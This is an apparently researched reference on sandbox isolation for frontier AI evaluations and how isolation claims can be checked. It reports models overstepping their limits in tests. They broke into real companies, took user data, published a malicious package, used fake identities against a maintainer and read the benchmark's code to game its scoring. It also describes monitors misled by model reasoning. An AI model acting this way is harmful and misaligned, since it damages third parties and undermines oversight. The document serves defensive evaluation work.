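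OpenAI narrowed the exception in October. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that its most advanced models now train on a stored version of the web. This reduces their access, but the announcement concerned training, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, OpenAI's agents then tested the new barriers and found holes. It is better that OpenAI found them than another company, but a barrier with known holes doesn't yet support an unqualified claim of isolation.

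The ban's scope also depends on the definition of "high-risk". On 18 August, OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to workloads involving Astra or its cyber models, and to all other cyber-related work. A repeat of ExploitGym would clearly qualify. The spreadsheet task from May might not if a less capable model were doing it, even though agents first probed the package server in that kind of run. The ban also covers "untrusted" workloads, which may include such cases, but OpenAI doesn't define the term.

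Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports that some experts think models with the strongest cyber abilities may need air-gapped tests. OpenAI's commitments do not require this.

### What outsiders can check

| Commitment | What an outsider can see | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No direct or transitive internet access | A failure, if it leaves traces on someone else's systems | The permitted connections and the full list of workloads covered |
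| Two network layers | Nothing | Whether the layers are truly independent, and which exceptions they share |
| Cached service as the only exception | OpenAI's public statements about it | Whether any part of the service that high-risk workloads can reach is online |
| Removal of Artifactory | JFrog's fixes to the product, but not the removal | What has replaced it, and what the replacement can contact |

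Outsiders can sometimes prove that isolation failed, but they can't confirm that it works. Hugging Face was able to find the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation only because the agents had already broken in. The name helped link the two companies' cases.

The published investigations don't settle the matter either. METR's researchers had access to about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought, but the scope of their work didn't include OpenAI's planned fixes or confirming the claims in OpenAI's report. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings and identify improvements, but OpenAI doesn't say that CrowdStrike tested the finished network. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report is almost all text, while Hugging Face's includes code and evidence from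 its systems.

OpenAI could clear up the largest uncertainty by stating whether any system that a high-risk sandbox can contact has its own connection to the internet.

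## How to compare a claim with the configuration, with wrongly connected tests as the example

A trace of connections will be inaccurate if the list it starts from is wrong, as it was in hacking tests that the security company Irregular ran for several AI developers in 2026. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but machines in the tests were online, and the models used them to break into real organisations' systems. Unlike OpenAI's models before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's models didn't need an unknown software flaw to get out.

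### What Anthropic's models could reach

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden information, the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company told the model every time that it was in a simulation without internet access. The company set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

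Anthropic began checking its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online and found three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs attacked the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account on 30 July.

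On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first review had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed some. Staff noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR's independent review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged and found no other case as serious.

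| Claude model | Open connection | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Directly from its own container | Took user data from a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target |
| Mythos 5 | Through login details it found in the exercise | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | Through the machines it was supposed to attack | Broke into unrelated systems near its target on the network |
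| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The same route as the research model | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's data |

The middle column shows where an inspector would have had to look. Trying to open a website from the model's own container would have exposed the first connection but probably none of the others. An inspector checking the claim "no internet access" has to test every machine the model might come to control, including its targets, and use every login in the exercise.

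Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for testing the connection directly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. But an open connection is present in every run on the same set-up, whether or not a model uses it. A single request from the right machine could have revealed in minutes what Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 runs.

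Monitoring a hacking test is also difficult because its logs are full of attacks by design. Irregular writes that most existing monitoring tools flag legitimate test activity as a problem. Anthropic found that one type of monitor it has since introduced would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A connection test avoids this problem because it only checks whether a request gets through.

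### How each company explains the open connection

In July, Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. It acknowledged that carefully testing every internet path before the runs would have helped expose the problem sooner. Irregular also writes that internet access was "unintentionally made available", and attributes most of the problems to its internet access controls.

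Neither company has published the agreement that should have settled who would keep the tests offline. Irregular says it allows some of its tests controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet, and that it often changes the settings between experiments. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who described the tests as typically internet-enabled and said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the source is right, someone had to turn off internet access for an offline test, and each side could easily have assumed that the other had done it.

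Anthropic could have caught the mistake with its own checks, but it had few. In August, it admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, which another company handled. It needed several layers, including explicit boundaries in the prompt, a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run.

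Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario". That fits the attack by Opus 4.7, where Irregular had invented a company name for the exercise and its background check missed a little-known real website with the same name. But a better name wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's other incidents, which came from different scenarios and also involved an open connection.

The two companies also assign responsibility differently from Meta. Meta publicly attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", while Anthropic approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's approach is more useful, whoever made the original error, because a developer that considers isolation its partner's job has little reason to test it.

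### Which other developers' tests shared the cause

| Developer | Date disclosed | What happened | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target | Yes |
| Meta | 5 August | Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems | Yes |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May | Yes |
| OpenAI | September | Six cases from training and testing unreleased models | No known link |

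OpenAI (2026) learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July. OpenAI had intended the test to be isolated and had told the model that there was no internet access, as Anthropic had. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website and found and used login details for it.

Reporters established most of what is public about Meta's case. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model changed the other company's internal systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the spokesperson who blamed Irregular's configuration.

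Google's case took the longest to become public. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had felt public disclosure was not required. Anyone relying on the developers' own announcements would have thought for seven weeks that Google's tests were unaffected.

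Gemini guessed passwords in one incident and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google's head of security engineering, quoted in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), said Gemini took the three websites to be part of its test and stopped each time it realised the site was real. Irregular confirmed that the cause was the same as in the other developers' cases.

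Irregular describes the disclosures as one underlying issue, so these cases are not independent evidence that four developers each configured a network badly. They show how much can depend on one supplier. If any customer had run a proper connection test on Irregular's environment, it could have protected the others too, provided that Irregular passed on the result.

In *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, Kanchwala describes OpenAI's six later cases, which include models hiding errors, misusing login details and moving files online, as well as communication between environments. These cases could have several causes, so a count of "wrongly connected tests" shouldn't include them without evidence about the networks.

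### When the internet access is deliberate

UK AISI reported another incident the day before Meta's disclosure, and it is easy to confuse with Irregular's. According to the *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July, using seven models. It deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

In ten of the runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July and contained the incident in about an hour.

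UK AISI hadn't claimed that the sandboxes were offline, and the virtual machines did keep the models separate from its other systems. An inspector who compared the claim with the configuration would therefore have found that they matched.

UK AISI chose to give its models unrestricted internet access, which was a mistake because downloading the tools they needed didn't require it. The models also had no specific instructions about how they could use the internet, although OpenAI says the prompt named several systems as out of scope. UK AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding to these exercises the detailed network controls that its other tests already had, and will require a justification each time someone wants to give a model internet access.

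Internet access also connected the runs to each other. One model posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later models found and used what it had posted. If models can write to public websites, a developer that claims to isolate its test runs from one another has to consider those sites too.

### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

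On 31 August, Anthropic published rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It has asked all of them to commit to the rules, and says it follows them internally as well. The network rules are short:

- By default, every cyber evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access.
- The only permitted outside connection is to the model's own API, the interface through which software sends it requests.
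- The API keys, which identify the account making a request, stay outside the sandbox.
- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation.

The model usually runs on the developer's servers, so a program in the sandbox may need the API connection to exchange messages with it. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the API key and add it to each approved request, so that code in the sandbox can't copy the key and use the account from somewhere else.

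The API connection still needs its own limits, as the flaw in Cowork's allowlist showed. An evaluator should allow only the API functions the test needs and have the proxy reject any request with a different key.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model leaves its permitted scope. The rules also call for a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during each run and ends the run if the model leaves that scope.

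Anthropic wants evaluators to look for weaknesses in the sandbox before they begin an evaluation. The model under test first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It does this without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This can reveal flaws that an ordinary connection test would miss, though one failed attempt doesn't prove that later attempts will fail.

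The evaluator must also confirm that each exercise is solvable, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when the model lost access to its target. The internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. Both exercises could have passed a check at the start, so the evaluator must confirm that the target stays available for the whole run, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours in the four incidents.

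Opus 4.6 tried to give up by using a command meant to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a clear option to stop, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. This result suggests that a working stop command, which is easy to provide, could prevent some attempts to look elsewhere.

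The weakest point in the rules is that they don't make anyone responsible for checking the configuration. Anthropic writes that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", but doesn't say whether the developer or the evaluator should do it, or from which machines. The same misunderstanding could therefore happen again. The rules would be stronger if they required a named person to sign off on the result.

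### Why boundaries should be instructions

Anthropic now tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in a prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the network open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim about the configuration becomes false.

A false claim can also make a model misread what it finds. A model told that it has no internet access may conclude that any website it reaches is part of the simulation, however real it looks. Mythos 5 reasoned in roughly this way. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

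The false prompt is only part of the explanation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should have been more careful about assuming that a model believes what it writes.

Anthropic's experiments, which replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run with different information added, give some support for using instructions. Evidence that the target was a real, long-established business made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two thirds of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, with the model's actions mostly limited to reading data. An explicit prohibition in the user's message reduced the rate to zero. In the original run, Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real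 but treated attacking it as permitted.

The effect may not last through a long test. Anthropic also inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 run that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came just before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the beginning might have had little influence by the end.

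An instruction is therefore worth including, but it can't replace a blocked connection, and neither wording is evidence that the connection is closed.

### Checking the configuration

The check has four steps, which apply to a developer's own tests as well as to an evaluator's.

**1. Each control should have a named owner.** This should be a person at one company, because two companies that share responsibility for a firewall rule can each assume the other has set it. Someone from the other company should run or watch the test, since the person who built a network tends to test the connections they remember. OpenAI planned in August to review how it agrees on isolation, login details, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Irregular intends to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers. Both plans would help, but a document can be wrong in the same way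 as Anthropic's prompt, so the remaining steps are still needed.

**2. Testing from inside the environment.** The tester sends requests from the sandbox and from every machine the model could take over. A good destination is a server that the tester's company runs on the internet, because a successful request then harms nobody and appears in the server's log. The tester should also send the same request from a machine known to be online. If that request fails too, the test is broken, and a failed request from the sandbox is not evidence of isolation.

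**3. Record the result.** A useful record gives the date, configuration version, machine, destinations tried, outcome and tester's name. It should include failures that have since been fixed. Such records would have helped Anthropic in July, when it had to identify which past runs might have had internet access but missed some of them.

**4. Repeat the test after every change.** Changes include a new target machine, a new login, a different setting or a firewall update. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of simulations, so nobody could repeat the test by hand each time. Software can send the test requests at the start of each run and stop the run if one gets through.

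For an offline exercise with one sandbox and one target, the plan might look like this:

| Control | Owner | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can't open outside connections | Evaluator | Contact the tester's server from the sandbox | No request arrives |
| The target can't open them either | Evaluator | Do the same from the target, with full control of the machine | No request arrives |
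| Logins in the exercise give no way out | Evaluator | Use each login, then contact the tester's server | No request arrives |
| The proxy allows only the necessary API requests | Developer | Request another API function, then use a different key | The proxy refuses both |
| The stop command works | Developer | Use it during a trial run | The run ends |
| The fictional names don't match real ones | Evaluator | Search for each name and check whether anyone has registered it as a web address | No match |

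The checks in the first two rows would fail immediately in a network like the ones Opus 4.7 and the research model used. If an exercise deliberately allows some internet access, the tester would instead try a permitted destination and several forbidden ones.

The last row can change even if the network stays the same, because a stranger can register a matching web address at any time, so Irregular now plans to repeat its name checks before each run.

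## How to turn a vague isolation claim into one that can be checked

A connection test can prove a claim wrong only if the claim is specific. Suppose a developer says its tests are "isolated", but a tester gets a request from one of them through to the internet. The developer can reply that it meant isolated from its production systems.

A reader can assess an isolation claim before any testing by imagining the most open network that would still satisfy it. If that network would be unacceptable, the claim gives no assurance, even if the real network is well isolated.

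### Six faults in the wording

| Fault | Published wording | Most open network that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| No system named | Anthropic: "In most of these evaluations, the environments are not connected to the internet" | Just over half the tests are offline, and the rest, including the riskiest, have full internet access |
| An adjective in place of a list of connections | OpenAI: "more isolated sandboxes" | The sandbox that failed in July, with one website blocked |
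| Only "direct" access denied | OpenAI: no "direct Internet access" | The sandbox can contact one server, which relays requests to any site |
| A design goal stated as a fact | OpenAI: "separate from OpenAI's internal infrastructure and the public internet" | If this describes the design, any network at all, since a mistake could leave it fully online |
| A standard cited "roughly" | Anthropic: "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Weight servers with ordinary internet connections and a software limit on outgoing data |
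| A plan read as a commitment | Anthropic's roadmap: isolated environments "in the near future" | Today's network, for as long as the company likes |

Anthropic's sentence about "most" of its cybersecurity evaluations may well be accurate, but readers can't tell from it whether a particular test was offline. Anthropic could fix this by naming the offline tests.

OpenAI's claim of "more isolated" is hard to check because OpenAI gives no starting point or list of what changed. Other adjectives have the same weakness. *Agent Sandboxing*, a blog post from OpenHands, a company that makes AI agents, notes that a "controlled" connection is not an "isolated" one, because a proxy is a networked service that can have flaws. The post recommends a private package server that holds only the necessary packages, and suggests Artifactory, the product OpenAI was using, as one option. "An internal Artifactory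 server" could therefore describe either OpenAI's network or the safer alternative. To tell which, a reader needs to know whether the server has its own connection to the outside.

In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI said its sandboxes were "separate", but it also described a shared package server that the sandboxes could contact and through which agents got online. The separation was therefore an aim rather than a description of the actual setup. OpenAI's wording was better on 4 August, when it wrote that Irregular's tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet" and then explained that the configuration was different.

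A heading can also make unfinished work look complete. Under "Changes made", OpenAI writes that supporting services "are being isolated, restricted, or replaced" and that it "is developing" tools to test its environments.

A developer can also state a belief as a fact. In July, Anthropic described the 141,006 runs it had reviewed as those "where Claude could have obtained internet access". In September, it described them as the runs in which "we believed" this was possible. The correction matters because other runs had also been online, and one of them contained the fourth incident.

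The phrase "roughly in line with RAND SL4" doesn't set a minimum. For example, *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces its limit on outgoing bandwidth at the network level, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The post reasonably calls this progress towards SL4, but two people could disagree about whether it is "roughly" SL4, and neither could prove the other wrong. A developer that cites a standard should list which of the required measures it has and which it lacks.

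### When the reader is at fault

The last fault in the table, presenting a goal as a promise, is usually the reader's mistake. Anthropic, for example, states in its policy that roadmap goals are "not hard commitments".

Journalists sometimes make a claim stronger when they shorten it. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that Anthropic tests models in a container that "prevents them from communicating with the outside world". But in the test it then describes, the system was meant to reach a small number of predetermined services, so its network access was restricted by an allowlist rather than cut off completely.

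OpenAI's incident was described in a similar way. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), a news report, describes a "locked-down test" in a "closed environment". Both phrases are inconsistent with the package proxy that OpenAI had disclosed four days earlier. Booth (2026) was more careful in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, attributing the phrase "highly isolated environment" to OpenAI and mentioning the proxy in the same sentence.

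But Booth also recounts how Anthropic's Mythos model emailed a researcher after getting out of its sandbox, and leaves out that the model had instructions to try to get out. Those instructions matter a lot for judging the model but hardly at all for judging the network, since the limit failed either way.

The word "escape" can also mislead by suggesting that a model defeated a barrier. Two accounts of Anthropic's July disclosure avoided this. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts the open connection with OpenAI's incident, and Open's *Claude Found the Internet* says that Claude did not escape in the usual sense. A reader who pictures an escape will want a stronger sandbox, but the first fix those tests needed was to close a connection.

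A reader can decide who is at fault by checking whether the developer's own document disclosed the open connection. If it did, the people who later wrote "sealed" or "closed" made the mistake. Otherwise, the developer did. OpenAI's first post is a mixed case because it called the network "highly isolated", which was too strong, but disclosed the main weakness later in the same sentence.

### Two sentences rewritten

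A checkable claim names the system, the permitted connections, where the limit is enforced, the most recent test and any exceptions. The italicized details in the two examples below are invented.

The first original is OpenAI's, from 28 July: "The ExploitGym evaluation environment did not provide the models with direct Internet access." A fuller version might read:

> During the ExploitGym runs of July 2026, each sandbox could contact its target and a package server that other research workloads also used. The package server had its own internet connection, for downloading software. *A firewall outside the sandbox's virtual machine blocked all other connections. On 7 July, our staff tested the firewall from inside a sandbox. They did not test which sites the package server could contact. There were no exceptions for individual runs.*

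This version is less reassuring than the original but far more useful, because readers can see the indirect route to the internet and the test that nobody ran. The claim can also be checked, since it is false if a sandbox reached any third system.

The second original is one line in Anthropic's list of security improvements: "Setting our computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default". Only the default block in this rewrite comes from Anthropic:

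> *Every computing cluster that we manage, including those on rented machines,* blocks outbound connections by default. *"Outbound" means to anything outside the cluster, including our other networks. We permit connections to two kinds of internal system: package servers and log stores, none of which can contact the internet. Firewalls outside the clusters enforce the rule, and code running in a cluster can't change them. We last tested every cluster on 1 October 2026. Eleven exceptions allow internet connections for software updates, and all of them expire by 31 December. The rule does not cover replies to customers' requests, which have a separate limit.*

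This claim would be false if there were a twelfth exception or if an update connection were still open in January. Under the original wording, someone who found two hundred open connections could not tell whether Anthropic had broken its rule or approved an exception for each one.

Developers can write isolation claims that can be checked. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators, for example, already allow only one connection, to the model's API, and require a check before every evaluation. To make an equally specific claim about its own clusters, Anthropic would mainly need to state how many exceptions it allows and when it tested the isolation.

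### Does the detail help attackers?

Publishing either rewritten claim would give a thief some information about the isolation. Anthropic's four stated reasons for redacting its risk reports are public safety, legal duties, intellectual property and privacy. The company also withheld most transcripts of its July incidents to protect the organisations its models had attacked. OpenAI did not answer questions from The Stack about its sandboxing strategy.

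Models under test may use published details too. OpenAI says that during the July attack, some agents that had got online read the ExploitGym paper and its public code to work out how the test would score them. A published list of a sandbox's connections could be just as useful to a model trying to escape.

These are good reasons to withhold some details, but outside experts can find serious weaknesses without the most sensitive ones. Within days of OpenAI's first post, two experts criticised the package proxy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor on safety systems at OpenAI, told Booth that the connection meant the environment was not truly sealed. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for supplying packages. Both criticisms relied only on the type of connection, since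 OpenAI had not yet named the product and had published no addresses or firewall rules.

They already knew that the proxy had failed. Still, if OpenAI had published the same sentence before the tests, someone might have raised the objection in time. An attacker would have gained little from it, since package proxies are common and an obvious thing to look for.

OpenAI has also discussed the type of protection it uses. In a public talk on 1 July, its engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj explained why it preferred small virtual machines to containers. If it is safe to publish the kind of virtual machine, it is probably safe to publish the kinds of permitted connection too.

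Clem Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, argues for openness in general. In a statement that OpenAI published with its first account of the attack, he said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He was mainly calling for broad access to AI for defenders, however, and his argument doesn't determine how much of a network diagram to publish. A reasonable division would be:

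| Part of the claim | Publish | Show only to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| System | The named test or class of servers | Machine names and locations |
| Permitted connections | The type of each, and whether it leads to the internet | Addresses and login arrangements |
| Enforcement | Where it happens, and how many separate layers there are | Products, versions and rules |
| Last test | The date, the kinds of machine tested and whether they passed | Full results and any unfixed flaw |
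| Exceptions | The number of each type, and the latest expiry date | The systems involved and the reason for each |

Some entries in the middle column could still be sensitive. If a test has just failed, publishing the result would reveal an open route, so the developer should close the route before publishing the dates of the failure and the fix. Listing an exception for "remote repairs by one contractor" would help a thief choose a target, so a broader label such as "maintenance" would be safer. The developer can publish product names once the danger has passed. OpenAI named Artifactory a week after its first post, when it had already told the manufacturer about the flaws.

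Anthropic's policy already has a procedure that could support this division. The company promises to note each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it. In a full external review, reviewers also judge whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic shares the final, unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, so it would struggle to argue that sharing them with one more person, bound by a confidentiality agreement, is too great a risk.

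### Does fixed wording block better controls?

In its policy, Anthropic asks for strong arguments because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It acknowledges that one developer's view of good safeguards "may be very different from another's" and hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

Network controls are a good example in Anthropic's favour. Suppose a developer had promised in 2025 that its sandboxes would always install packages through an internally hosted proxy, which would have sounded responsible. After the attack on Hugging Face, the developer would have had to break that promise in order to remove the kind of component that had failed.

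The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds that developers' plans for protecting their riskier internal models are often vague or missing. It argues that companies should commit to particular improvements, set dates and report their progress. But it also warns against designing the strongest possible system without regard for the people who have to work in it, and asks companies to keep updating their plans.

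A developer can avoid most of the conflict by specifying the outcome and leaving the method open. For ExploitGym, the commitment might be "No code in the sandbox can send data to any system outside the company, by any route." The developer could meet it with several designs, and switch between them without changing the commitment. OpenHands proposes a private package server with no outside connection. Keirstead suggests that people or separate agents fetch the packages and leave them in a read-only location. He also mentions hardware data diodes, which he says are standard in high-security tests. OpenAI's July network would have violated this commitment, even though it fitted the statement about "direct" access.

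The outcome has to be something a tester can observe. RAND lists specific measures for SL4 but defines the level by the attackers a system should withstand, and it is hard to settle whether a system would withstand them. A tester can much more easily check whether a request from a sandbox reached an outside server.

A single isolation rule won't suit every system. OpenAI says some of its research workloads were meant to run without internet access, while others needed limited browsing or packages. A rule strict enough for ExploitGym would make some of that other work impossible, and loosening it to allow all of that work would make it nearly worthless for ExploitGym. The developer needs a separate commitment for each class of work, and a stated way of deciding which class a new test belongs to.

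A tester can't try every possible route, so a commitment to an outcome is more credible if the developer also describes its current method. The outcome belongs in the safety framework, the document that binds a large developer most strongly in California. The method can go on a separate, dated page that engineers update whenever they find a better method.

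## How to grade isolation in tiers

Developers don't share a scale for isolation, so two tests described as "isolated" can allow very different network access. After its incidents, Irregular wrote that the field urgently needs to discuss standards for internet access in tests of unreleased models, and promised a white paper on the subject. METR and UK AISI already grade isolation in their own testing systems, but in quite different ways.

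### Hawk's two levels

METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two settings for tests on Hawk, "standard" and "strict". Sandboxes at both levels start with no internet access, and the main difference is who can grant it. At the standard level, the task's author can grant full internet access with one line in the file that defines the sandbox. At the strict level, the person who launches the evaluation controls access through a separate configuration file. If that file allows no internet access but the task is configured to have any, Hawk will not start.

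This matters when a team runs tasks that other people wrote. At standard, someone has to read every task's sandbox file to know what the tests can reach, while at strict they only need to read the launcher's file. Strict also removes special privileges from the task's containers and normally puts a barrier between their code and the host's kernel. Standard is the default unless the people who run a Hawk installation have chosen strict.

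The word "strict" doesn't tell a reader how much of the internet a test can reach, because the launcher can permit any amount:

| What the launcher permits at strict | What the sandbox can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Contact nothing outside its own test |
| Two package sites, with Hawk's proxy on | Fetch files from those two sites |
| The same two sites, with the proxy off | Send those sites any web request, including uploads |
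| An asterisk | Contact the whole internet |

Hawk matches host names exactly and refuses wildcards, so permitting hf.co, a Hugging Face address, does not permit the separate servers that supply some of Hugging Face's files. This is inconvenient, but it means the list shows every permitted destination. If the person launching the test forgets to list a host, Hawk gives no error. The connection fails during the test, and the model may get a low score for a reason unrelated to its ability.

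The two middle rows differ in the proxy. By default, it accepts three types of web request, all meant for fetching or asking about content, with at most one byte of attached data. It also refuses any site whose name resolves to a private network address, so a public-looking name can't be used to reach internal machines. For sites that need a login, the proxy can add one to approved requests. But the operator of a Hawk installation can turn the proxy off, so the same launch file can give a much more open network on one installation than on another.

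METR acknowledges that data can still leave inside a permitted web address. At 100 characters each, the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July would fit in 48 web addresses of 2,000 characters. The permitted site's owner, or anyone who can read its logs, could then recover them.

Hawk can also run a sandbox with no network card. On installations that use Nitro, Amazon's system for small virtual machines, a strict sandbox that needs no network normally runs this way. A sandbox without a card may still have network access, because Hawk can forward its traffic through the machine that runs it, either to named hosts or, if the launcher writes an asterisk, to any public address. A reader who learns that a sandbox has no network card should still ask what that machine will forward.

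### The model provider's own tools

Some AI companies offer web search, page fetching and code execution as part of their model service. These tools run on the provider's computers, so the sandbox's network rules don't affect them. METR advises users to treat enabling any of them as granting network access, and to leave them off in high-risk tests that aren't about the tools themselves.

A Hawk operator can turn on a restriction that rejects requests for these tools. The restriction also rejects requests that refer to an image or file by its web address, since the provider's servers would have to fetch it. The error message names the rejected item but not the setting that would permit it, because the model under test might read the message.

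The restriction applies only when the whole set of evaluations is marked strict and uses limited credentials. If only one task in a standard set is marked strict, that task's sandbox gets the strict network rules, but the model can still use the provider's web search. Hawk shows a warning about this to the person launching the set.

### UK AISI's separate network axis

UK AISI's sandboxing protocol rates the network separately from the host and the model's tools. Its network axis covers control over the model's interaction with external systems, including the internet. UK AISI intends the scheme to help a senior person responsible for the test and a technical lead choose suitable protections case by case. Its Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, also matches containment to the risk of the work.

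Virtual machines and network access are rated separately so that a good rating for the first doesn't obscure an open network. UK AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026 would get a good rating for its virtual machines but the lowest rating for its unrestricted network. Averaging the two would obscure the problem that led to the incident.

### A scale for comparing claims

The scale below is this reference's proposal, and no developer or standards body has adopted it. It rates the network separately, as UK AISI does, and distinguishes between naming a site and limiting what a sandbox may send there, as Hawk does. Each rating combines a reach tier, from 0 to 4, for what the system can contact with an assurance grade, from A to C, for how well anyone has checked this. For example, "3B" means tier 3 with grade B.

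| Reach tier | What the system can contact | Pass test | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The open internet | None | None |
| 1 | Named destinations, directly | Requests to unlisted destinations fail | Open-ended browsing |
| 2 | Outside content, only through a proxy or cache that limits requests | As for tier 1; the proxy also refuses forbidden types of request and can't itself contact unlisted sites | Most posting and uploading; programs that can't use the proxy |
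| 3 | Nothing on the internet, directly or indirectly, with the limit enforced in software | No request reaches an outside server, even through shared services or name lookups | Live data; web search; software that nobody loaded in advance |
| 4 | Only a physically separate network, with controlled transfers | No cable or wireless link leads outside, and every transfer has a matching approval | Models served from outside; remote work; quick updates |

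The four outcomes in the Hawk table correspond to tiers 3, 2, 1 and 0, from top to bottom.

A system's least restricted route sets its tier. A sandbox that gets packages through a tightly limited proxy (tier 2) is still at tier 0 if it also sends its logs to a server that can open any website and will relay requests. Routes through any machine the model might take over, such as the target in a hacking exercise, also count.

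A network with a proxy can still be tier 1 rather than tier 2. Docker, which makes widely used container software, gives each of its agent sandboxes a proxy that can restrict which sites the sandbox contacts and blocks traffic other than web requests. A sandbox restricted to a short list of sites this way is tier 1, because the proxy doesn't inspect the content of web requests and so presumably allows uploads to the permitted sites as well as downloads from them.

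The tier 2 test also covers what the proxy can contact, whatever the proxy's purpose. Hawk appears to limit which hosts its proxy can contact. METR tells users to check which hosts appear in the proxy's own network policy, which is separate from the proxy's decisions about individual requests.

Tier 3 needs one exception, for the link between the sandbox and the model under test. On Hawk, a program called the runner sits outside the sandbox. It sends the model's commands in, collects the results and passes them to the model, which may be on another company's servers. If it is, every test sends some data from the sandbox over the internet. This is compatible with tier 3 if the code in the sandbox can't open the link or choose where the results go, and the model has no web tools of its own. The developer should still disclose the link. Tier 4 has no such exception, so the model has to run inside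 the separate network.

If nobody has listed a system's connections, a reader should grade it as tier 0. That may underrate a well-built network, but the developer can easily correct the grade by publishing the list.

### What each assurance grade requires

- Grade A: the developer or evaluator has asserted the tier. There may be a design document or a configuration file, but no record of a test before each run.
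- Grade B: the operator, meaning whoever runs the environment, performs the pass test before each run and records the result. A run that fails the test does not start.
- Grade C: someone independent of the developer and the evaluator has tested the configuration in use, and has kept evidence that another person could examine. The operator also continues the tests required for grade B.

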